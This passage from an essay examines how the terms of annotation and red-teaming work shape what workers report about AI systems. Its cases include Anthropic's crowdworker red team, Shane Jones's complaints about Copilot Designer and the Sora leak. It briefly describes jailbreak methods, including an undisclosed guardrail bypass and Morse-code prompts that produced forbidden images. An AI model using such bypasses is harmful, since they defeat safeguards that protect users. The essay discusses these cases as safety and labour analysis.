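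The contracts are solid evidence, but the reporters could not connect Ismail's transcripts to any of them. He may have been helping a company build a voice assistant. Appen did not respond to the reporters. The reporters also asked several military units for records, and one sent 720 pages with everything blacked out.

Appen's managers often didn't know the purpose either. One who ran teams of Somali workers said he once felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could not get further answers. If Ismail had raised a concern, it would probably have gone to a manager like him, who could not have confirmed it or reassured Ismail.

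In *Done Data Work?*, Krystal Kauffman (2026) describes how she began to see the purpose of a project she worked on. She had studied geology, and from late 2016 she enjoyed marking whales, cranes and Galapagos tortoises in aerial and satellite images for GeoHIVE, a client on Mechanical Turk. Several years after GeoHIVE joined the platform, it asked her to mark border crossings, giving footpaths and lone tyre tracks in a desert as examples. A set of 10 to 15 images paid between 25 and 65 cents. She did a few, felt sick about it and stopped for good. She looked up GeoHIVE's owner, Maxar, only after stopping, and found that it had contracts with the US Departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

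She still doesn't know what the labels were for. She refused because of a suspicion, and lost work that she liked. Her case also suggests that telling people the purpose once, when they join, isn't enough, because an honest description of GeoHIVE in 2016 might have been about wildlife.

Annotators can sometimes tell from the material that their work is for surveillance. Cox (2025), in *Flock Uses Overseas Gig Workers to Build its Surveillance AI*, reports that Flock, whose cameras track vehicles in thousands of US communities, uses freelancers in the Philippines to classify footage of American people and cars. The freelancers could presumably tell that the footage came from street cameras, whether or not they knew what the police did with it. The public found out because Flock accidentally left training materials and a progress panel exposed online.

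### When the harm is visible

Telling workers the purpose of a task would achieve little if they would do harmful tasks anyway. Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar (2014), in *Information Extraction and Manipulation Threats in Crowd-Powered Systems*, tested whether they would, using 1,140 Mechanical Turk workers, with at least 140 in each condition. They posted two five-cent tasks under different client names. In the "target" task, workers typed the text in an image. The "attack" task sent workers to the target task with instructions to do something there for the attacker. In the baseline condition, workers only had to finish the target task and click "done", and 73.8% did.

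In one experiment, the attacker asked workers to copy out the details of a credit card shown in the target task. 62.1% sent back the details when the card was an obvious fake with the name "Card Holder", compared with 32.8% when it was a photograph of a real-looking card. The researchers had made up both cards, but workers had good reason to think the second belonged to somebody.

The two-thirds of workers who didn't steal the card number probably didn't all refuse. More than a quarter of workers failed to finish even the harmless baseline, presumably because they lost interest or found the task confusing. Comparing the two cards gives a better estimate of refusal, because the work was nearly the same. The realistic card cut the completion rate by 47%, so roughly half of the people who would otherwise have done the task seem to have balked at it.

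In a second experiment, the attacker told some workers to type "sun" for a scrawl that could be read as "sun", "fun" or "gun", and 75.0% completed the task, about the same as in the baseline. Others had to type "sun" for a word that plainly read "length". Significantly fewer completed that version, and only 28% of those who did typed "sun". The rest accepted the task but typed the correct word, a form of objection that a count of refusals would miss.

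These workers stood to lose only five cents and had no manager or monthly wage, so a rater on a three-month contract would probably refuse less often. The harm was also unusually easy to recognise, because a stolen card number has an obvious use. Lasecki and colleagues couldn't tell why people dropped out, and some may have worried more about being banned from Mechanical Turk than about the cardholder. The study covered only one platform and is more than a decade old.

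The same researchers tested the effect of pay the following year in *The Cost of Asking Crowd Workers to Behave Maliciously* (Lasecki, Teevan and Kamar, 2015). About a third of workers were again willing to hand over information that looked sensitive, and higher pay could double that share. Two-thirds is about the share who had copied out the obviously fake card in 2014, so higher pay may have overcome most of the reluctance. *Preserving Privacy in Crowd-Powered Systems* (Lasecki, Gordon and colleagues, 2015) cites a study by other researchers in which workers were similarly wary of posting lost phones to a service that promised to return them, and notes that workers' forums help discourage such jobs.

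A client could also get past this much refusal by reposting the tasks, but a halved completion rate, if the client noticed it, would be a strong signal that something about the tasks disturbed people. The Maven labellers could not have sent such a signal, because they had no reason to hesitate over a picture of a building.

### Reasons for not telling workers

Clients sometimes withhold context to protect the people in the data. Lasecki, Gordon and colleagues built a system that cuts an image into pieces, so that workers can find and mask private details without seeing the whole picture. In a small test, everyone recognised a face from half of it, but only 40% recognised it from a tenth. This is a good reason to hide part of an image, but not to hide the project's purpose, which a client can explain in a sentence without showing anyone's face.

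Clients may also worry that workers who know the purpose will see what they expect to see. The handwriting experiment gives some support for this. Without instructions, people most often read the scrawl as "gun", but when the attacker told them to type "sun", that became the most common answer. Grainy aerial images are often ambiguous too, and an annotator who has heard that the client is looking for armed men might find more of them. However, telling people exactly what to type is a much stronger push than stating a general purpose. The worry justifies hiding the answer a client hopes for, and perhaps the details of what it will do with each label, but not hiding the fact that the client is military, least of all from people still deciding whether to take the job.

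Commercial secrecy is a good reason to hide an unreleased product from competitors, at least until its launch, but a client can often tell workers that a project is for surveillance without revealing its own name or plans. Secrecy was also harder to justify for Maven once the project had become public. But when The Intercept later asked whether crowdworkers were still contributing, Google referred the question to Figure Eight, which didn't answer.

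Zittrain wanted employers to disclose who they are and why they want the work, and wanted people to be able to opt out, according to *Zittrain on the Dark Sides of Crowdsourcing* on Eric Goldman's blog. Kauffman, who accepts that some work is classified, asks only that workers be able to exclude themselves from weapons and surveillance projects by ticking a box when they join a platform. This would be easy to add, since platforms already ask what phone people own and filter tasks by the answer. The client would not have to reveal anything about a particular project.

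Such a box would spare people work they object to, but it would do less to protect the public, because it would screen out likely objectors much as xAI's question to job candidates did. It also could not cover data that a vendor collects for one purpose and later sells for another. Someone would also have to decide which projects count as weapons or surveillance. If the client decided, Google could have pointed to its own description of Maven as non-offensive and left it out of the weapons category.

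## Red-teamers who opt out and red-teamers who go public

Unlike the annotators who labelled Maven's images, red-teamers know from the start that their work might do harm, because their job is to produce harmful output. A red-teamer succeeds, for example, by getting a chatbot to explain how to poison a neighbour.

A red-teamer's objection can therefore be to the task, the product, or the terms of work. Some may be unable to face writing about suicide all day. Others may be content to do the testing but think the results are too bad for a release, or may object to the pay or a ban on publishing what the tests find. A remedy for one of these objections rarely helps with the others. For example, a skip button spares someone the suicide prompts but doesn't make the product safer, and withdrawing an unsafe product doesn't improve anyone's pay.

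### Anthropic's early red team

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to attack its language models. It found 307 on Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The workers made 38,961 attacks, according to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022).

A worker first wrote a short plan for the attack, and chatted with the model, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two answers and picked the more harmful one. At the end they rated how well the attack had worked, from 0 to 4. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". It then used their choices from the largest batch of attacks to train a reward model for safer versions of the chatbot, so their judgement shaped the models.

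In its instructions, Anthropic warned red-teamers about what they might see and encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. Nobody had to cover any particular topic. Anthropic also suggested breaks, walks and switching to milder tasks now and then.

A smaller group, all from Upwork, later read and rated 1,000 of the finished conversations. Reading someone else's attack is in one way worse than writing your own, since you can't choose the subject. Anthropic therefore showed these reviewers a preview of each conversation and let them skip it. It paid them by the hour, at $20 or more, so skipping a conversation barely reduced their pay. On Mechanical Turk it paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, or at least $15 for someone who finished two sets in an hour. Paying per set rewards speed, and some workers reused a template that asked for an insult starting with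 a given letter, changing the letter each time.

Ganguli and colleagues report that the red team enjoyed the work and had no significant negative emotions, but the published figures come from only 49 survey responses by 15 people, all of them reviewers rather than members of the main red team. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average for "upset" was 0.31 and for "afraid" 0.24, while "attentive" scored 1.73. These averages are reassuring, but they could hide a few people who were having a bad time. An average of 0.31 across 49 responses adds up to about 15 points, which could come from fifteen scores of 1 or from three 4s and a 3. The survey was also optional and went out only after someone had completed ten tasks, so it would have missed anyone who hated the work and left early.

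Letting red-teamers choose their own topics can leave some subjects undertested. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common subjects in the sample that the reviewers tagged. Ganguli and colleagues don't say that people avoided these subjects because they were distressing, and there are other possible reasons, such as a lack of ideas. But avoidance would also make attacks on these subjects less common. About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks, or over 600 each, so the dislikes of a few dozen workers could leave a large gap in the testing.

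Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one out of every 200 conversations about self-harm. If the red team holds 1,000 such conversations, the chance of missing the fault is under 1%. If most people avoid the subject and the team holds only 50, the chance is about 78%. This is a reason to count what people avoid and look for others who are willing and properly prepared to do it, not to force anyone to write about self-harm. Without that count, a developer could easily conclude that the model is safe on a topic the red team had avoided.

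The workers had no say in whether a model was released. Anthropic assigned them to models at random without telling them which one they were attacking. It asked them on a form how far each attack had succeeded, but not whether the model was fit for public release.

### Why task designers leave out the warning

An opt-out is useful only if people know what they would be opting out of. For *Locating Risk* (2025), Qian, Shaw and colleagues interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced safety tasks, for 60 to 90 minutes each. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in universities, and nearly all were in the United States. Nine had designed tasks in which workers write prompts to provoke a model into harmful output. The researchers recruited the interviewees through social media, publications and referrals, so they were probably more interested in the subject than the average designer.

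Even so, many of them were unsure about warnings, and some saw no need for one. One assumed that crowdworkers use the internet so much that little would shock them. Another thought an honest description of the task was enough, and a third used keywords such as "toxicity" as a hint.

Other designers worried that warnings and screening would shrink the pool of workers and slow the project down, in a field where speed matters. They can, but the problem seems manageable. If a designer needs 300 workers and a warning puts off 40% of those who open the task, 500 people have to open it. The designer doesn't pay the 200 who leave at the warning, so the main drawback is the delay.

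A better reason to withhold a warning is that it can change the answers, just as annotators who expect armed men in a drone image might find more of them. One designer therefore preferred to describe a task vaguely, as collecting opinions about a computer system, and another would withhold even an abstract warning in some experiments. This is reasonable if a study is meant to measure people's first reactions. But the argument hardly applies to red-teaming, because the instructions already ask workers to make the model say something vile, and a warning that it might do so adds no information.

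A warning can also screen people out, like xAI's question to job candidates, and the workers who remain may judge harmful answers too mildly. One designer turned off the platform's filters for sensitive content because the project needed people who would react to the material. Hiding the risk is a bad way to solve this problem because it upsets people who never agreed to it. The designer could instead tell sensitive people what the task involves and pay them properly for a short session.

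One participant, a designer, argued that the warning should wait until the second or third task because beginners are easily upset. This is backwards, because a warning is most useful to someone who has never seen such material.

Almost nothing requires designers to warn workers. One designer said their company had guidelines on informing workers, but that there would be "no consequences" for ignoring them. Unusually, another company had a quality department that checked every task before launch. University researchers needed approval from an ethics board, but all of them said their boards had exempted the projects from the stricter rules on human subjects.

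Several designers did warn people, partly because they thought workers who felt fairly treated would come back and do more careful work. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly, and suspected that the workers were trying not to think about what they had read. If that's right, warnings make the reports more candid as well as being kinder to workers. But this is one designer's impression, and Qian and colleagues didn't compare answers with and without warnings.

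### Leaving halfway

In a later study by the same research group, *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), a researcher held individual one-hour design sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three people from crowdsourcing platforms. Participants described their experiences, then proposed and criticised possible warnings, filters and ways to opt out. The study can't show how common a problem is, because it included only 11 workers and the researchers recruited most participants by referral. It is more useful for finding out how an opt-out that looks fine on a screen can fail.

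Opting out can fail at the start. Few workers remembered any platform asking whether they would accept sensitive tasks. The researchers showed them a possible yes-or-no sign-up question, with a note that the platform couldn't guarantee to keep such material away. One worker said that if people answer no, the material shouldn't keep appearing. Someone from a platform acknowledged that such a question gives the company "some cover". The waiver that xAI gave its tutors could serve the same purpose.

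People also don't always know their limits in advance. One worker learned only by watching a violent fight that they never wanted to see anyone injured again. Another had got used to the material, which may mean that the person is coping or that they have stopped noticing. Designers also disagree on what "sensitive" means. Some thought of violence, but one thought it referred to private information about the workers. A single choice at sign-up can't deal with all this, so workers need to be able to leave after a task has begun.

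Workers who quit a task usually lose money. One designer in the interviews told workers they could quit at any time without harm to their standing, but they would lose their pay for that task. A worker in the design sessions said a task had become far too distressing but they had "no option than to complete it", though they would have liked to skip the worst parts. Several others wanted at least partial pay for the work they had done. Some designers agreed, and one pointed out that they would still want to use the unfinished data.

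A platform representative suggested offering a choice between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same pay. If all questions take equally long, someone who declines the harmful one works five times as long for the same money. Workers who need the income would be under much more pressure to accept the harmful question than those who don't.

Higher pay for distressing work has a similar drawback. Workers suggested $30 to $50 an hour, while one had been getting about $12.50. Some designers were open to paying more but worried that the money would tempt people to ignore the warning. One proposed paying a bonus without advertising it. That would reduce the temptation, but workers couldn't consider the bonus when deciding whether the task was worth it.

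Early exits can also distort what designers learn. One designer in the interviews noticed that their platform showed its feedback form only to people who finished. Suppose that 100 people start a task and 25 find it upsetting, of whom 20 quit. Five of the 80 who finish are upset, so the form would show that about 6% of workers were upset when the true figure is 25%. Another designer had altered a survey tool so that a feedback box popped up when somebody tried to leave. This is an easy fix, as long as the box is optional. A worker in the design sessions had skipped a feedback form because they were too stressed to fill it in, and someone that stressed should be able to leave without completing one.

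WellLabeled, a project that four Stanford students finished in spring 2024, had already proposed some of the same remedies. The students wanted companies to explain assignments at the start, blur graphic images and let people move to less toxic projects. Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes how they met representatives of Scale AI and of Turkopticon, a worker-run group that supports people on Mechanical Turk. Turkopticon told them about a worker who had unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide. The students had a budget of at most $1,000 and didn't run a survey or test anything, so their conclusions are sensible suggestions more than findings.

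Moving to another project is better than quitting only if the other project pays as much. At Sama, labellers who moved off OpenAI's explicit texts lost their bonus. The students heard that distressing work is often the best-paid work a person can get, so workers are less free to turn it down than they seem.

They also thought red-teaming might give workers more control than content moderation does. Anthropic's project supports this, because its red-teamers chose their own subjects, while a moderator has to take whatever is next in the queue. But red-teamers have this control only if their instructions allow it, and they lose it when a vendor orders 200 prompts about child abuse by Friday.

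### What an opt-out can't reach

A well-designed opt-out protects the worker, and limited evidence suggests it also improves the reports. People who can skip a subject without losing pay have less reason to rush through it or type a single word just to finish.

None of this gives a red-teamer any influence over the release. A red-teamer who skips a prompt about bomb-making tells the developer only that they would rather not do that prompt, not that the model is unsafe. One who finds fifty ways to get bomb instructions gives the developer much more information, but the developer still decides what to do about it.

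Permanent staff have more security than crowdworkers, but Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* that they may still be unable to refuse a request to red-team. They may also be unable to speak publicly without breaking company norms or a secrecy agreement. All four writers work at Microsoft Research, though the essay doesn't draw on internal information. Another Microsoft employee had objected publicly in the months before the essay appeared.

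### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his spare time. He did not work on the product and nobody had asked him to test it, so he had nothing to opt out of. Copilot Designer makes pictures from written prompts and relies on OpenAI's model DALL-E 3. Jones was willing to produce disturbing pictures with it, but he objected to Microsoft offering it to everyone, including children.

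On 1 December 2023, Jones told his managers he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's guardrails. They told him to report it to Microsoft's security incident system too. According to GeekWire, Microsoft replied the same day that the issue didn't seem to affect its network or accounts, closed the case and suggested he try OpenAI's website. He did so on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter deleted immediately and would explain why later. He deleted it. *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, his letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, says he was still waiting for the explanation in March (Jones, 2024).

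Both companies said they had investigated his technique and that it did not get past their safety systems. Jones maintained that it did, and outsiders can't tell who is right without the details. His other complaint is easier to check because it doesn't depend on the technique. When he typed only "car accident", Copilot Designer sometimes added a woman in her underwear. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2023 that an early version of DALL-E 3 could produce suggestive pictures, especially of women, from innocent prompts. So the companies knew about this fault, and the dispute was about whether to offer the product anyway.

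Jones had better access than any rater in the earlier cases. He met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer, and an internal post of his in February 2024 got more than 70,000 views. But the official reporting route worked poorly. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email address that went to five people, and it issued no tracking numbers. A senior leader on the product told him that they did not receive the reports sent there about their products. Jones contrasted this with Microsoft's mature system for reporting and responding to ordinary security flaws.

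Jones first asked Microsoft to withdraw the product. When it refused, he asked it to add a warning for users and change the Android app's rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". The second request was modest, and it is hard to see a good reason to refuse it. The case for withdrawal is less clear. Jones told O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, that ChatGPT used the same model but had safeguards that already dealt with many of the problems. If so, Microsoft could have fixed many of them with better filters and kept the product running.

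On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington state's attorney general. On 6 March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. He sent the board more than 200 worrying images. CNBC broke the story the same day.

Microsoft made two publicly known sets of changes. In late January, after explicit fake pictures of Taylor Swift spread online, it said it had strengthened its safety systems. Users of a Telegram group linked to the pictures had reportedly used Microsoft's Designer among other tools. Jones had warned of this sort of abuse, but Microsoft was reacting to the pictures.

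The second set of changes was in place by 8 March, two days after the letters. Copilot Designer now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", and refused to draw teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). It also warned users that repeated violations could get them suspended. Stuff (2024) tried the three blocked phrases and got a refusal each time. Microsoft said in a statement quoted by Neowin that it was continuously monitoring and adjusting its filters.

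Publicity almost certainly prompted Microsoft's changes, and continuous monitoring is a weak explanation for their timing. Jones had complained internally about images of teenagers with rifles by mid-February at the latest, and nothing happened. Microsoft blocked that request, along with the others, within two days of the press reporting it.

But the fix was narrow. CNBC could still get violent pictures of car crashes, as well as pictures of Disney characters that might infringe copyright. Blocking a phrase doesn't change what the model draws when someone words the request differently, and it also blocks harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a "pro choice" march.

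Microsoft could have gone further. In February 2024 Google had stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, after an outcry over images such as people of colour in Nazi uniforms. Millions of people saw Google's embarrassment, whereas Microsoft faced one engineer's collection of examples and a few days of bad headlines.

Copilot Designer stayed on the market throughout. AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, found no public sign that the FTC or the board did what Jones asked. Jones kept his job, unlike Levario at GlobalLogic. But he was senior, directly employed and, by March, well known, so a freelance red-teamer shouldn't expect the same treatment.

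OpenAI later thanked him publicly for another discovery, that people could get forbidden pictures by writing the prompt in Morse code. A company has more reason to welcome a report like that than a request to withdraw a product, even from the same person, because it can close the loophole without giving up anything it wants.

### The Sora leak

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put up a page on the website Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with it. In an open letter, they wrote that OpenAI had invited them as early testers, red-teamers and creative partners. They complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback unpaid for a company valued at $150 billion. They also needed OpenAI's approval before they could share any video. They objected to these terms, not to AI as a tool for artists, and they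 didn't claim that Sora was too dangerous to release.

Within about three hours, OpenAI shut off access for all the artists in the programme, not only those behind the leak. It replied that participation was voluntary and that nobody had to give feedback or even use the tool.

So the artists could already opt out completely, but they wanted to be paid and to publish freely, and leaving would achieve neither. Unpaid testing doesn't always cause resentment. More than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, but people could attend that event for fun. Gillespie and colleagues observe that AI companies often offer outside experts prestige, credits for using their models or job prospects instead of money. They also point out that OpenAI featured its red-teaming prominently when it announced Sora in early 2024, which lends some support to the artists' suspicion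 that they were there partly for publicity.

The approval rule matters more for safety than the missing pay, because testers can warn OpenAI about a fault but need its permission to warn the public. OpenAI had a fair reason to control the output of an unreleased tool that makes realistic video, since a convincing fake could do damage before anyone knew such fakes were possible. But the same rule would let the company hold back a clip that showed a serious fault. Anthropic's researchers admitted in 2022 that most organisations that red-team their systems have strong reasons not to share the results, and they listed bad press among the drawbacks of publishing their own data.

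There is no sign that the artists had found such a fault and been stopped from showing it. The leak also gave them no power over the launch, because Sora ran on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI could switch it off at any time. OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT subscribers on 9 December, 13 days after the leak.

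## How pay, scoring and the choice of paymaster affect honest reports

The artists who leaked Sora complained publicly about their terms. Most raters keep working, and the client takes their ratings as honest opinions. But a rater who earns less by reading carefully, or who could lose the job by disagreeing with colleagues, has good reason to report something other than what they think. The client may never notice, because a rating given in haste or out of fear looks the same as a sincere one.

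### Careful work at the rater's expense

Suppose a vendor pays raters $1 for each pair of answers they compare. A rater who only reads the answers takes four minutes per pair and earns $15 an hour, while one who also checks the facts takes eight minutes and earns $7.50. If checking turns up one serious error in every 20 pairs, the careful rater spends 80 extra minutes and gives up $20 for each error found, and the client pays nothing extra for it.

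The median wage in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey of American data workers was $15 an hour. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks between April and July 2025, so unhappy workers were probably more likely to answer. Respondents worked for 28 vendors and had a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year at the median wage. 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities, and few people in that position can afford to spend unpaid time checking facts.

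A time limit can work like a piece rate even for someone on an hourly wage. One respondent works for Telus, a large vendor, checking whether YouTube videos break the rules. This worker said that a video can last three hours when the task allows five minutes, and that Telus pays only for the five. At $14 an hour, which two Telus raters gave as their wage, a rater would earn $1.17 for watching the whole video. A rater who stops after five minutes sees less than 3% of it. If that rater reports no violation, the client can't tell from the label that most of the video went unwatched.

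A former red-teamer on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, described having two hours to make a model misbehave and earning nothing if the task expired first. Suppose such a task pays $30, a familiar trick works nine times out of ten, and a new kind of attack works three times out of ten. The familiar trick earns $27 on average and the new attack $9, so red-teamers have a strong reason to keep finding faults that the developer already knows about. If expired tasks leave no record, the developer also can't see how often attacks failed.

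Skipping a task can also cost a rater money, because there may be no other task to move on to. Two-thirds of the respondents spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% get paid when there are none. One Telus worker, who had watched videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, thought opting out of such material might mean not working at all.

The survey's most quoted figure is that 87% of respondents "regularly" get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, but this seems to include everyone who did not answer "never". About 46% said it happens several times a week or more, which is a better measure of "regularly" and still very high. Someone who doesn't understand a task could say so, but only 14% of respondents found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. Nearly a third had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during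 the suspension. A rater who doesn't know what triggers a suspension will probably avoid doing anything unusual, including raising a safety flag.

### Work the client can reject

Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject finished work, refuse to pay for it and still keep the data. *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2015 survey by Janine Berg in which 94% of crowdworkers said they had had work rejected or had not been paid for it. Rejections often result from unclear instructions, so a worker can lose money because of the client's mistake and have no good way to dispute the rejection.

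A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rate, and many clients accept only people with a rate above 95%. Someone with 960 approvals from 1,000 tasks has a rate of 96%, and 11 more rejections in a row would bring it below 95%. A single client who rejects one batch could therefore shut the worker out of jobs from many others.

Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine Mechanical Turk workers while they labelled tweets for sexist hate speech. Most put the client's instructions ahead of their own judgement. One called being subjective "a big no-no" because many clients won't pay for it. Another said the rules didn't always match their own idea of hate speech, "but uh, you follow the rules". The exception was a man in his sixties with a long record on the platform, who felt he had "a bit of power in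 the system" to take his own view.

A sample of nine people is too small to show how common this is. The study also admitted only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%, so anyone who had argued with clients and lost was unlikely to qualify. The sample is therefore a poor guide to crowdworkers in general, but a fairly good one to those whose labels clients use.

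Raters aren't being dishonest just because they follow the client's rules. A client that wants to apply one definition of hate speech to a million posts would get useless labels if each rater used their own. But the client shouldn't treat the labels as independent evidence, for example that the public finds a chatbot's answers harmless, if the raters were only reporting what they thought the client would accept.

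### Agreement scoring

Vendors often judge raters by how closely their ratings match other raters' or a preset key. Suppose a vendor gives the same 100 chatbot answers to a group of raters, most of them in a hurry, and keeps only those who match the majority on at least 90. One careful rater correctly flags 15 dangerous answers that the others passed, and agrees with them about the rest. She matches on only 85, so the vendor removes her. To stay, she would have had to suppress five of her 15 correct flags.

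Now suppose the majority caught five glaring cases, which she flagged too. A rater who passes all 100 answers without reading them disagrees with the majority only on those five, and so matches on 95 and keeps the job.

The careful rater's position is worse than this, because she doesn't know which of her 20 flags the others missed. If she drops flags at random, three-quarters of them will bring her into line with the majority and a quarter will put her out of line. Each dropped flag therefore gains her only half a match on average, and she would have to drop ten to reach 90. She would do better to guess which dangers her colleagues are likely to overlook and leave those unreported, but those are the subtle dangers that the client most needs her to report.

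A stricter threshold lets a rater keep fewer flags. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company expected people who rate AI answers to be 97% accurate. At 97%, the careful rater could keep only three of the 15 flags, even if she knew which ones they were, and keeping them would leave no room for the ordinary differences of taste between any two raters. GlobalLogic's consensus meetings can put similar pressure on a rater in person.

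Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a careful rater always catches a fault that each hurried colleague has a 30% chance of noticing. With two colleagues, the majority flags the fault about 51% of the time, but with four, it does so only 35% of the time. Majority voting improves on individual judgement when most people are more likely to be right than wrong, and hurried raters facing a subtle danger may not be. Denton and colleagues recommend that dataset builders consider releasing individual answers along with the majority answer, and check whether particular groups of raters consistently disagree. Releasing individual answers would preserve the careful rater's flags in the data, but it wouldn't protect her from losing her job.

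Vendors need a way to catch people who click at random, and agreement scoring is an inexpensive one. On yes-or-no questions, a random clicker matches the majority about half the time, so a threshold of 75 would remove nearly all of them and keep the careful rater. It would not remove a rater who approves every answer. To detect that rater, the vendor could mix in ten answers that specialists have already found to be dangerous and see who approves all ten, since the careful rater would catch them.

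The vendor would have to pay for the specialists' time and replace the test items before raters learned to recognise them. Such a test also can't protect a rater who thinks the guidelines are wrong, because the answer key follows the guidelines. GlobalLogic's raters would have been in this position if they still wanted to mark a repeated slur as a violation after the rule changed.

### Doing what the client expects

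Fieldwork at annotation companies suggests that fear of losing pay is only part of the explanation, and that a secure wage wouldn't solve much of the problem.

For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang spent several weeks at two companies in 2019 and interviewed 24 people there and elsewhere in the industry. The company in Buenos Aires paid its roughly 200 data workers a regular salary at the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour. The one in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. Despite these different contracts, managers at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

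One job at a company in Sofia was to label faces for a recognition system on mobile phones. The client's email told annotators to sort each face by sex, age and one of seven "ethnicities", which included Caucasian, Chinese, Korean and Latino. The researchers thought these categories were not at all obvious from a photograph. The annotator who managed the project was surprised by their questions. He said everything was clear, and nobody on his team had asked him about it. An intern at the company suspected that clients preferred a vendor "that doesn't ask too many questions". The founder considered the project controversial but doubted that clients would spend time or money on such concerns.

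These annotators mostly found the labels self-evident and assumed the client knew best. Unlike the careful rater in the example, they weren't hiding an objection out of fear. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, described an earlier job on which she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it. She then concluded she had been wrong all along. When another client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the quality analyst tried to guess which ones the client would like. Better pay or a skip button would not have produced many warnings from people who thought like this. They would first have needed to know what the labels were for and that the client wanted to hear their doubts.

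Several annotators in Sofia spoke little English and gave short, simple answers, which may have made them sound more compliant than they were. But Elisabeth and the interviewer were both speaking their own language, and she also deferred to the client.

Fear and pressure are easier to see in India, even among people with regular jobs. Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 annotators, most of whom worked on driverless cars as employees of annotation firms. Managers commonly raised the daily target as soon as most people could meet it. One annotator's target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Work that failed the quality check came back the next morning and didn't count towards that day's target. After several rounds of checking, the firms usually delivered data that was about 98% accurate, and some wanted no errors at all.

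One annotator had a batch rejected because he hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, which the original guidelines didn't ask for. He pointed out that the distinction didn't matter where a fence kept the car off the grass. He may have been wrong about what the client needed, but his argument was about how the car would use the data, and his superiors attributed his objection to laziness. Only one of the 25 could recall the client adopting a suggestion, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labelling tool. Wang and colleagues worked for Google, a large buyer of such data, so they had little reason to exaggerate the industry's faults.

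Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2023) observed how two Indian annotation centres scored their annotators in the summer of 2022. Whenever a quality checker changed a label, the centre recorded an error against the annotator, so a correct label counted as a mistake if the checker wrongly changed it. The centres combined marks for accuracy, speed and "goodwill", which covered how compliant annotators were, how readily they took on tasks and how often they asked for time off. An annotator who refused a task on principle was therefore unlikely to get full marks.

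The annotators' managers could do little to protect them. On one project, a trial run showed the team could manage 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70. That would have cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60. While team leaders argued with the client about such targets, more senior managers were asking the same client for more work.

None of this fieldwork compared the labels raters produce under different contract terms, so it can't show how much more honestly they would report if the terms changed. The best evidence on that comes from another industry.

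### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Private firms audit many of these plants. Their auditors visit three times a year, measure what comes out of the chimney and the drains, and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chooses and pays its own audit firm.

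The system had strict safeguards on paper. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked about half at random and made four changes there:

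- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

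The remaining plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of these plants, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports under each arrangement with actual conditions.

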